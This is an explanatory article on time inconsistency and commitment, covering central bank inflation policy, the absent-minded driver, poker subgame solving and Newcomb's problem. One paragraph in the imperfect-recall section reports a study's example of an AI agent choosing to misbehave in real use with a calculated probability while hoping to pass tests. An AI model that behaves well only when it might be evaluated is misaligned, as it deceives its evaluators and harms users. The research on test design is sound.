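In the last row, the bank makes the best choice it can, given that people expect inflation of 2. Cutting inflation to 0 would push output 2 below normal and raise the loss to 16, and choosing 1 or 3 would give a loss of 10. The bank is not short-sighted either. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker takes the whole future into account.

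Now suppose the bank compares policies instead. If it always chooses inflation of k, and the public knows this, the loss each year is 4 + k², which is lowest when k is zero. This calculation uses the same model and loss function as before, but e now changes with the policy, whereas in any single year it is already settled. Both calculations are correct, but a bank that makes the best decision each year loses 8 every year, while a bank that always chooses zero inflation loses 4.

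Bellman's principle of optimality doesn't apply here because it requires the rest of the environment to stay the same when the agent changes what it would do later. People's expectations depend on what the bank would do after they form them, so changing that policy also changes their expectations.

### Time inconsistency and commitment

A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to adopt but is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes to act, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Zero inflation is time-inconsistent in this model, because once people expect it, the bank does better by choosing 1. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics called this problem the key insight of their paper. Commitment means arranging things in advance so that the agent can't depart from the policy, or would lose too much by doing so.

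The same problem arises outside monetary policy. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses, but the government would want to protect any that were built. Suppose the houses are worth 3 to their owners, levees cost the government 5, and floods would do 8 of damage without the levees.

| | Value to society |
|---|---|
| No houses | 0 |
| Houses with levees | 3 − 5 = −2 |
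| Houses without levees | 3 − 8 = −5 |

Once the houses exist, the government should build the levees. People know this, so they build the houses. If the government could commit to building no levees, nobody would want to live there and society would be better off by 2. A law against building on the flood plain would have the same effect.

Patents raise the same difficulty. After someone has invented a drug, society gains most by letting every company copy it, but if inventors expect this, they have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose abolishing patents on each new invention as it appeared. Economists instead ask how long patents should last as a general policy.

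Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had found a similar conflict within one person. Suppose someone gives a benefit today a weight of 1, a benefit next year a weight of 0.5, and a benefit in two years a weight of 0.4. She can have 10 next year or 15 the year after. Today she values the 10 at 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the 15 at 15 × 0.4 = 6, so she plans to wait for the 15. A year later, the 10 is available immediately and she values it at 10 × 1 = 10, but she values the 15 at 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, so she takes the 10.

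Strotz proved that a person will always keep to such plans only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, as with the discount factor γ. Otherwise, she can precommit, for example by joining a savings scheme that makes it hard to withdraw money early. Strotz chose to have his nine-month university salary spread over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. If she can't precommit, she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, which he called consistent planning.

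Strotz's saver changes how she weighs the two years as they approach, but the central bank has the same loss function throughout. Its plan conflicts with its later choice because people forecast that choice before the bank makes it, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. A plan can also conflict with later choices when nobody else's expectations change, as happens with the absent-minded driver.

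### Reputation

A law that fixed inflation at zero would solve the bank's problem if nobody could repeal it. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether a bank's concern for its reputation could make it follow such a rule without a law. They assumed that people trust the bank if it did what they expected the year before. If it surprises them, they spend the next year expecting the inflation rate it would choose without a rule, and then they trust it again.

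With the numbers above, a surprise reduces this year's loss from 4 to 2 and raises next year's from 4 to 8. Next year counts for γ times as much, so the bank should keep its promise if

4γ ≥ 2, or equivalently γ ≥ 0.5

A less patient bank can't make people believe in zero inflation, but it may be able to keep a weaker promise. If γ is 0.3, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is 0.5. By surprising people who expect 0.5, the bank would gain 1.125 this year and lose 0.3 × 3.75 = 1.125 next year, so it has no reason to break the promise. Keeping the promise leaves it with a loss of 4.25 a year, far better than 8.

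Barro and Gordon used a slightly different loss function, in which each extra point of surprise inflation is as valuable as the last. In their version, one year of distrust is never enough to support zero inflation, and the lowest rate that the bank can credibly promise is

(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

times the rate without a rule. This is about 5 per cent of that rate if γ is 0.9 and a third of it if γ is 0.5. They expected inflation to rise in wartime, when governments care less about later years and have more to gain from a surprise. Unexpected inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. In 1981, when the United States owed about $1 trillion, one extra percentage point would have saved the government about $10 billion.

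One weakness of this solution is that Barro and Gordon could not explain why distrust should last one year instead of five, and different lengths support different inflation rates. The solution also fails if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last year the bank has no reputation left to protect, so people expect it to choose 2. Lower inflation the year before can't change that, so they expect 2 that year too, and so on back to the first year.

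### Conservative bankers and inflation targets

Another remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that this can make society better off by its own standards, but that the banker's dislike of inflation should have a limit.

Suppose the banker multiplies the inflation term in the loss function by w. Inflation without a rule then falls from 2 to 2/w. If nothing else affected the economy, society would want w to be as large as possible. But suppose that after people have formed their expectations, an event such as a change in oil prices moves output up or down by 2 with equal probability. The bank can offset part of this by changing inflation, and a banker with a high w offsets less of it.

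| Weight on inflation (w) | Average inflation | Output above or below normal | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 6.94 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.82 | 7.38 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A banker with a weight of about 3 is best in this example. But a bank that could commit to zero average inflation, while still responding to each event as society would want, would have an average loss of only 6. Barro and Gordon also found that the ideal rule lets inflation vary from year to year when the benefits of surprise inflation vary.

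*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes a way to reach this result without commitment. The government gives the bank society's own weights but sets an inflation target below the rate it wants. Here the target would be −2. The bank would still be tempted to raise output, so its yearly choices would bring average inflation up to zero. This works if one year's output has no lasting effect on later years.

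Both solutions assume that the government will not interfere with the banker. The economist Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a contract between a government and its central bank will "merely relocate" the temptation. Once people expect low inflation, the government is tempted to change the target or replace the banker for the same reason the bank was tempted to create surprise inflation. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply that political institutions can make such changes slow, difficult or impossible. If changing the target requires a new law, people may adjust their expectations before the law passes.

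### Independence and inflation

Economists have tested these ideas by comparing countries whose central banks differ in their independence from the government. They usually measure independence using the laws that govern each bank, including those on who appoints its governor, how long the governor serves, who makes the final decision on policy and whether the bank must lend to the government.

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 developed countries using data from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, but independence had little apparent effect on growth or unemployment. Walsh (2005), in *Central bank independence*, reports that in data from the 1970s, moving from the Bank of England's level of independence to that of Germany's central bank was associated with a four-percentage-point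 fall in annual inflation.

The inflation rates in the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) show the contrast. Most of the early indices rated the German and Swiss central banks the most independent.

| Average annual inflation (%) | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Switzerland | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
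| United States | 7.1 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| United Kingdom | 12.6 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Italy | 12.5 | 11.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Average of 18 countries | 9.7 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

This correlation doesn't show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that countries where powerful groups oppose inflation tend to have both low inflation and independent central banks. If so, a government that made its bank independent without the support of such groups would see little benefit. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence had little effect on inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries.

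Causation could also run from inflation to independence. In early studies of developing countries, legal independence was not associated with low inflation, but countries that frequently replaced their central bank governors had higher inflation. Walsh notes that politicians may have removed governors for resisting inflation or for failing to control it.

Comparing a country before and after it changes its laws gives better evidence, because many of the differences between countries no longer affect the result. Parkin (2014), in *The Effects of Central Bank Independence and Inflation Targeting On Macroeconomic Performance*, examined 26 advanced economies between 1980 and 2011. He found that inflation became lower and steadier when a central bank became more independent, with no effect on output or unemployment, and that adopting an inflation target was more effective. Masciandaro and Romelli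 (2018), in *Beyond the Central Bank Independence Veil*, measured independence in 65 countries for each year from 1972 to 2014, which lets researchers follow more reforms over time. But governments choose when to reform, and they may do so when voters have become less tolerant of inflation.

Researchers had many reforms to study. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* (2010), none of the 72 countries with data for the 1980s had a strongly independent central bank, but 28 of 96 did by 2003. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, did not become more independent over this period, yet US inflation fell too.

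Even if independence reduces inflation, it may not do so for the reason given in Barro and Gordon's model. The Congressional Research Service reports that the results for industrial countries seem to depend mainly on whether a central bank can refuse to lend to the government, and very little on the rules for appointing its board. This suggests that some of the inflation came from governments paying their bills with new money. The evidence also fits Rogoff's model poorly. In that model, a conservative central banker allows larger swings in output, but researchers have not found them.

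Laws can also be a poor guide to how independent a central bank is in practice. A government can pass a law that protects the bank and then appoint a governor with close ties to the ruling party. In 2018 the economist Carola Binder found that, on average, about ten per cent of central banks were under political pressure, and that this pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

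Politicians may want more inflation because they are impatient. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, points out that lower interest rates begin to raise output and employment within two or three months but take a year or two to raise inflation. A politician facing an election in six months would get the benefit before the vote and the inflation after it. Someone who cares little about later years could prefer higher inflation even when choosing a permanent policy, so this argument does not depend on a conflict between yearly choices and the best policy.

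### Whether a bank can simply decline

McCallum's other, more basic objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* is that economists should not assume that a bank with no way to commit itself will create too much inflation. A bank that understands the model can see that yearly choices lead to a loss of 8 and a zero-inflation rule to a loss of 4, so it can follow the rule. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, similarly thought a central bank could avoid the problem by aiming for the normal level of unemployment instead of trying to push below it.

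Blinder's solution, a bank that wants an output gap of 0 instead of 2, works in the model. The bank's loss is then (x − e)² + x². When people expect no inflation, choosing none gives a loss of zero, so the bank gains nothing from a surprise. But the bank is no longer pursuing society's goal, which is still a gap of 2. It avoids the problem by having different utilities, much as Rogoff's banker does.

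A bank could instead keep society's goal and follow the rule anyway, as McCallum suggests, accepting a loss of 4 each year when it could have had 2. Kydland and Prescott assumed a policymaker who takes the best action in the current situation, and showed what follows. They didn't prove that a bank can't follow the rule. A bank with the same goals and the same model of the economy would choose differently if it judged each action by the policy that action belongs to.

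The harder problem is getting people to believe the promise of zero inflation. A bank that planned to surprise the public would make the same promise, so people may wait to see what the bank does. If they expect inflation of 2 and the bank chooses 0, its loss that year is 16 instead of 8. If people believe the bank from the next year on, it then saves 4 a year and, without discounting, recovers the extra loss after two more years. If they take longer to be convinced, the recession lasts longer.

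American inflation fell without any increase in the Federal Reserve's legal independence, which is some evidence for McCallum's view. But a bank that wanted to protect its reputation would also be expected to lower inflation. If a bank knew that its decision was its last, it would create surprise inflation if it cared only about its reputation, but not if it followed the rule for its own sake. Central banks rarely know this, so it is hard to tell from their record which kind they are.

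## The absent-minded driver and a coin-guessing game

The central bank's best plan conflicts with its yearly choices because the public forecasts those choices. A driver who can't remember how far he has gone seems to face a similar conflict, although nobody is forecasting what he will do. A two-player coin-guessing game raises a related problem, which programmers had to solve before computers could play poker well. The driver and the players know the rules, but the best move depends on the policy it is part of.

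### The driver's best plan

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He needs the second exit from the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he drives past both he must spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. They form an information set, a group of situations that a person can't tell apart when choosing, so he can't plan to continue at the first and leave at the second.

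An agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had. The driver has an extreme form, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness, because he can reach the same information set twice on one trip.

If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving each choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is

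p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The expected payoff is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, so he should continue with probability p = 2/3. This gives him 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

The driver has to randomise separately at each exit. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a single random choice among complete plans, made before the game starts. This wouldn't help the driver, because each complete plan gives him 0 or 1, and an average of the two can't exceed 1. A behavioural strategy randomises afresh at each decision. The mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957 that a lone agent never needs to do this unless it is absentminded. If an agent meets each information set at most once, its expected payoff is linear in the probability of each action, so a probability of either 0 or 1 is always at least as good as anything in between. The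 driver's expected payoff is a curve because he uses the same p at both exits.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical example. A company runs the same recommendation program on many phones that can't communicate during the day. If the program follows a fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the company learns very little. If each phone chooses at random, the company can compare the results.

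### Second thoughts at the exit

The driver sets off with the best plan and sees an exit. On nine typical trips, this is what would happen:

| Where the trip ends | Trips | Payoff per trip | Exits seen in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second exit | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Motel | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Nine of the 15 exits he sees are first exits, so his credence that he is at the first exit should apparently be 9/15, or 3/5. Now he reconsiders his plan. If he is at the first exit, continuing with probability p from now on is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. On average it is worth

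0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This peaks at 1.8 when p is 1/3, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He seems to have a good reason to change his mind, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would see an exit. But if he continued with probability 1/3 at every exit, he would average only 1 per trip, instead of the 4/3 he would get from his original plan.

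At an exit, the driver values even the original plan at 1.6, compared with 4/3 in the bar. This is because the driver is now averaging over exits instead of trips, so trips that reach the second exit count twice, and only those trips pay anything. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, credits Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with pointing out that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip while in the bar but refuse to sell it for that amount at an exit.

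Switching to 1/3 gives him reason to switch again. He now reaches the second exit less often, so his credence in being at the first should be 3/4, and the same calculation then gives 1/2 as the best probability of continuing. The calculation gives back the probability he is already using only when that probability is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 per trip.

### Changing only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox. At an exit, the driver can decide only what to do there. He makes the choice at the other exit when he is at the other exit, so he should take it as given. If he follows the plan there, his options now are worth:

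- Exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their original paper and proved that the best plan always passes the test in problems of this kind. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, found a counterexample, but only by relaxing the usual assumption that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set.

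The same test gives different answers for other plans:

| Planned chance of continuing | Credence in first exit | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The road and the payoffs are the same in every row. A driver who knows both perfectly still can't work out the expected payoff of exiting until he knows his own policy, because the policy affects how likely he is to be at each intersection and what he will do next.

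The principle of optimality fails here because the driver can't tell which exit he has reached. Bellman's method would start at the second exit, where leaving is best, then work back to the first, where continuing is best. The driver can't carry out that pair of choices, because any change to his rule for the second exit also changes what he does at the first.

### What remains disputed

Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that the driver must take his other choice as given. If he reasons his way to a new decision at one exit, he will probably reason the same way at an identical exit later. They thought both ways of reasoning had some appeal but neither was always right.

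They also said that the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then always to continue, which gives him 1. But as the first row of the table shows, he would expect 2 from leaving at the exit he has reached, even if he changes only that choice. If he plans always to exit, he would rather continue. So the reply by Aumann and colleagues supports the best plan only if the driver can randomise.

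Others, including Schwarz (2008) in *The Absentminded Driver*, dispute the credence of 3/5. Schwarz argues that the paradox depends on counting exits. Every trip includes at least one exit, so seeing one doesn't rule out any trip, and the driver could keep the probabilities he gave each trip when he was in the bar. If he also assumes that he uses the same p at both exits, his expected payoff is again 4p − 3p², and the best choice is still p = 2/3.

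Piccione and Rubinstein had considered credences like these and found a drawback. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone faces a decision once or twice, and she can't remember whether she has faced it before. If she keeps her credence in each result at 1/2, she will accept a bet that pays $1.10 if she faces the decision once and loses $1 otherwise. But when she faces it twice she takes the bet twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents on average.

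Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to how the problem is set up. He would treat the driver as two agents, each equally likely to be the one at the first exit, so that neither ever acts twice. If both must behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that one agent could also always exit while the other always continues. This would earn 2 on average, which the original driver can't achieve.

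In the more recent *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea argue that the driver does learn something at an exit, namely that he is not already on the bad road. They conclude that if he updates on this and uses the same p throughout, he should continue with a probability of about 0.53. They accept that this differs from the best plan he could make in the bar, and that a driver who could bind himself in advance would find neither probability fully satisfactory.

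Everyone agrees that 2/3 earns the most per trip, and Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that a driver who can commit himself should commit to it. The dispute is about how he could justify it at the exit. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues describe two consistent ways to do so. He can count exits and change only his present choice, or he can count trips and treat whatever he chooses now as his choice at both exits. Neither method gives him a reason to depart from the best plan. Problems arise if he counts exits but changes both choices together, because counting exits gives longer trips extra weight, which can then distort his decision.

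### Finding plans for forgetful agents

A plan can pass such a test without being the best one. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, forgets which it chose, and chooses again. It gets 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice and 0 otherwise. If it plans to go left both times, changing either choice alone reduces its payoff from 1 to 0, so it sticks to a plan worth half as much as the best. An agent with perfect recall couldn't get stuck this way, because if it went right the first time, it would remember and go right again.

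Forgetting also makes planning harder. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues report that an agent with perfect recall can find its best plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game tree. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan solved only small problems, with at most about 100,000 positions. Methods that look only for a plan no single change would improve handled problems with millions of positions. These methods found the best plan on the small problems in the main comparison where it was known, but the researchers also constructed a problem on which they end up arbitrarily far below the best.

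One of their test problems concerns AI safety. Evaluators may want an AI agent to be unable to tell a test from real use, so that it can't behave well only when someone is checking. Suppose an agent gets 1 for behaving well in real use, 10 for misbehaving there, and 0 if it misbehaves in a test, because then nobody deploys it. If it faces one test and behaves well with probability p each time, its expected payoff is p(10 − 9p). This is the driver's problem with 10 in place of 4, and the agent does best with p = 5/9, or about 0.56. With two tests the best p rises to about 0.74, and with nine tests the agent should always behave well.

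### The coin-guessing game

The second game comes from *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). Player 1 tosses a fair coin and looks at it without showing it to Player 2. She can then sell the coin, which brings her 0.50 if it is heads and costs her 0.50 if it is tails, or make Player 2 guess which side came up. She pays him 1 if he is right, and he pays her 1 if he is wrong. Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 gains, and gains whatever she loses, even when she sells the coin.

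Suppose Player 2 guesses heads with probability h. Making him guess is then worth (1 − h) − h = 1 − 2h to Player 1 when the coin is heads, and 2h − 1 when it is tails. She compares that value with the sale price and takes whichever is higher.

| Chance that he guesses heads | Her best result with heads | Her best result with tails | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (guess) | −0.50 (sell) | 0.25 |
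| 1/4 | 0.50 (either) | −0.50 (either) | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 (sell) | 0 (guess) | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 (sell) | 1 (guess) | 0.75 |

Player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. He can't hold Player 1's average payoff below 0, because she can break even by always selling.

If the sale prices are swapped, so that selling costs her 0.50 on heads and earns her 0.50 on tails, then by the same reasoning he should guess heads three quarters of the time. If he still guessed heads only a quarter of the time, she would make him guess whenever the coin was heads and sell whenever it was tails, and he would lose 0.50 per game. Yet the guessing stage is the same as before, since he has the same two guesses, knows just as little about the coin, and wins or loses the same amount.

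He also can't find the right probability by asking which guess is better once he has to make one. One of Player 1's best policies is to make him guess equally often when the coin is heads and when it is tails, and against that policy both guesses are right half the time. His probability matters because of how she would respond if he changed it. At the original prices, if he guessed heads more than a quarter of the time, she could sell every coin that landed heads and make him guess only when it was tails.

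Unlike the driver, Player 2 makes only one choice and forgets nothing. The condition that fails here, as with the central bank, is that the environment is fixed. Player 2 must use one policy for both heads and tails, and how often he faces each depends on how Player 1 responds to that policy. In checkers, an opponent can also anticipate replies, but both players can see the position, so finding a better reply can only help.

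### Why a poker position can't be solved alone

Poker has the same structure on a far larger scale. A player who bets may have a strong hand or be bluffing, and the right response depends on what she would have done with other hands. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix bet sizes, has about 10¹³ decision points. Checkers has far more positions, but researchers had to solve limit hold'em as a whole because they couldn't divide it into independent positions. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for that approach.

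Programs for large games therefore start by solving an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that treats similar hands or bets as the same. The solution gives them a rough policy for the whole game, called a blueprint. When play reaches a particular position, the program computes a more detailed policy for the rest of the hand, which is called subgame solving. The coin game shows how this can go wrong.

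Suppose Player 2's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeit and pay 1. In the blueprint, Player 1 makes him guess three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. The simplest method, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe, assumes that she behaves this way. The odds are then three to two in favor of heads, so he should always guess heads. But Player 1 need not follow the blueprint. She can sell whenever the coin lands heads and make him guess only when it lands tails, which raises her average from 0.50 against the blueprint to 0.75.

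A safe method ensures that the new policy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint. Against the blueprint, making Player 2 guess is worth 0 to Player 1 with heads and 0.50 with tails. The program adds an imaginary option that lets Player 1 take the amount for her side of the coin instead of entering the position. It then looks for a Player 2 policy that gives her no reason to enter with either side. If Player 2 never forfeits, any probability of guessing heads between 1/2 and 3/4 meets this condition.

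Brown and Sandholm compare several refinements. One existing method, Maxmargin, maximizes the smaller of the two improvements over the blueprint, which leads Player 2 to guess heads with probability 5/8. Their own method, Reach, also considers what Player 1 gave up by not selling the coin. With heads, she could have sold it for 0.50, so Player 2 can let her do somewhat better in the guessing stage without making entering more profitable than selling. He can then concentrate on lowering her payoff when the coin is tails. Another of their methods replaces the blueprint's amounts with estimates of what Player 1 would get if both players played perfectly. In the coin game, correct estimates produce the best policy.

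| Player 2's method | Chance that he guesses heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with some forfeits | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with Reach | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Correct estimates | 1/4 | 0 |

All the successful methods use information about the rest of the game. The program needs only an estimate of how much each of Player 1's possible hands could have earned elsewhere, not her full policy there. If those estimates are wrong, the new policy can be easier to exploit than the blueprint.

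The researchers tested the methods on smaller versions of no-limit hold'em. They measured how much a perfect opponent could win, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. In one version, with the possible hands sorted into 200 groups, the blueprint lost 284 and unsafe solving cut this to 66. With 30,000 groups, the blueprint lost only 41, but unsafe solving lost 397. The basic safe method lost 23, and a combination of estimates, Reach and other refinements lost 9. Unsafe solving often works well in practice, but it isn't reliable.

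Brown and Sandholm also repeated the process during a hand. If an opponent bet $101 but the abstraction included only a $100 bet, earlier programs treated the two as equal. The new method instead solves a new subgame that includes the actual bet. These techniques were an important part of Libratus, which in 2017 became the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit hold'em. DeepStack, another poker program, used a similar approach, and in 2019 Brown and Sandholm reported superhuman play in poker with more than two players.

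Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues credit much of this progress to regret matching, a family of algorithms that choose each action in proportion to how much better it would have done than the policy so far. They also report that the best current methods for solving large games rely on abstractions with imperfect recall. For example, a poker program may forget how it classified its hand in an earlier round to classify the present hand more finely. Like the driver, it then has to use one rule in situations where different actions would be best, but the game becomes small enough to solve.

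## Newcomb's problem and agents that predict themselves

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In it, someone predicts an agent's choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. People can agree about every probability and payoff and still disagree about what the agent should do. A poker player faces a related problem, because he has to consider how his opponent would respond if he changed his policy.

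### One box or two

An agent has two boxes in front of her. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already filled the boxes and left. He put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

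| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the action. If the predictor is right with probability q whichever choice she makes, the two actions are worth:

- One box: 1,000,000q
- Both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000

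Taking one box has a higher expected payoff than taking both if q, the predictor's accuracy, is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. If q is 0.99, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

Causal decision theorists count only what a choice can bring about. The opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice can't change that. If m is her credence that it is full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000m and taking both is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000, so they conclude that she should take both, whatever m is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, this argument applies even if the predictor is certain to be right, because an agent who takes one box and finds a million would still have done better by taking both.

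An accurate world model supports both calculations. If its states include the contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. If they include only what the agent can see, records of earlier players would show that those who took one box usually found $1 million. Both sides accept these facts. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe the rival theories as different ways of using a world model to work out what would happen if the agent took each action.

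Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 per cent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent towards one. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same survey, reports a wider gap among specialists, with 73 per cent of 48 decision theorists favouring two boxes and 21 per cent favouring one.

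The smoking lesion problem shows why many philosophers reject the evidential rule. In this imaginary case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people want to smoke and gives cancer to 99 per cent of those who have it. People without the lesion have a 1 per cent risk. An agent values smoking at 1,000 and avoiding cancer at 1,000,000. Suppose 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion but only 20 per cent of non-smokers do. By the evidential calculation, smoking is worth 207,000 and refraining 794,000, so she should refrain. But she would be giving up something she enjoys without making cancer any less likely.

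Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who notices her desire to smoke has already learned the bad news, so she learns nothing more by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares note that versions of evidential decision theory that use this reply to allow smoking also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Choosing before the prediction

If the agent can choose a policy before the predictor studies her, her policy affects the prediction, so even a causal theorist should calculate that one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. She would pay up to $979,000 for a device that forced her to take one box, but nothing for a device that stopped her smoking, because it would have no effect on the lesion.

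One-boxers and two-boxers agree about the best policy, just as economists agree that a central bank should commit to low inflation if it can. They disagree about whether that policy determines what the agent should do once the boxes are in front of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal theorist who thinks it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but irrational to actually take only one. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and two-boxers are poorer because of their situation.

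Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action, it is rational to act predictably as if you had. They also deny that the problem is unfair. A predictor could reward people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't show whether they choose well. Newcomb's predictor instead gives the million to anyone who will predictably take one box, however they reach that decision.

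In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example, the best policy differs from the evidential choice as well. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she promises to pay $1,000 when they reach the city. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she means it. Being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, paying can't improve her situation. An evidential theorist agrees that she shouldn't pay, since she already knows that she is safe. But if she can foresee that she won't pay, she can't honestly promise to. An agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), while one who would refuse loses $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000).

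Many people think she should pay, but they may also think she owes something to a person who saved her life, which weakens the support their view gives to choosing by policy. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure without the debt. The predictor fills the second box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. The most common view here is that she should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should take only the second box, and that intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told are poor evidence.

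### Paying after losing the toss

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov describes a case in which the agent pays and gets nothing, unlike the hitchhiker, who has had her lift when she pays. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

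Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After she hears the result, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs her nothing. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents would refuse at this point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

| Problem | Causal choice | Evidential choice | Best policy in advance |
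|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

A symmetric version of the problem removes the role of luck. In the original, choosing by policy can lose money only when the coin lands tails, so its success might be attributed to luck. In the symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one who always refuses gets nothing. A causal theorist can still point out that, after either result, the payer would have been $100 richer if she had refused that once.

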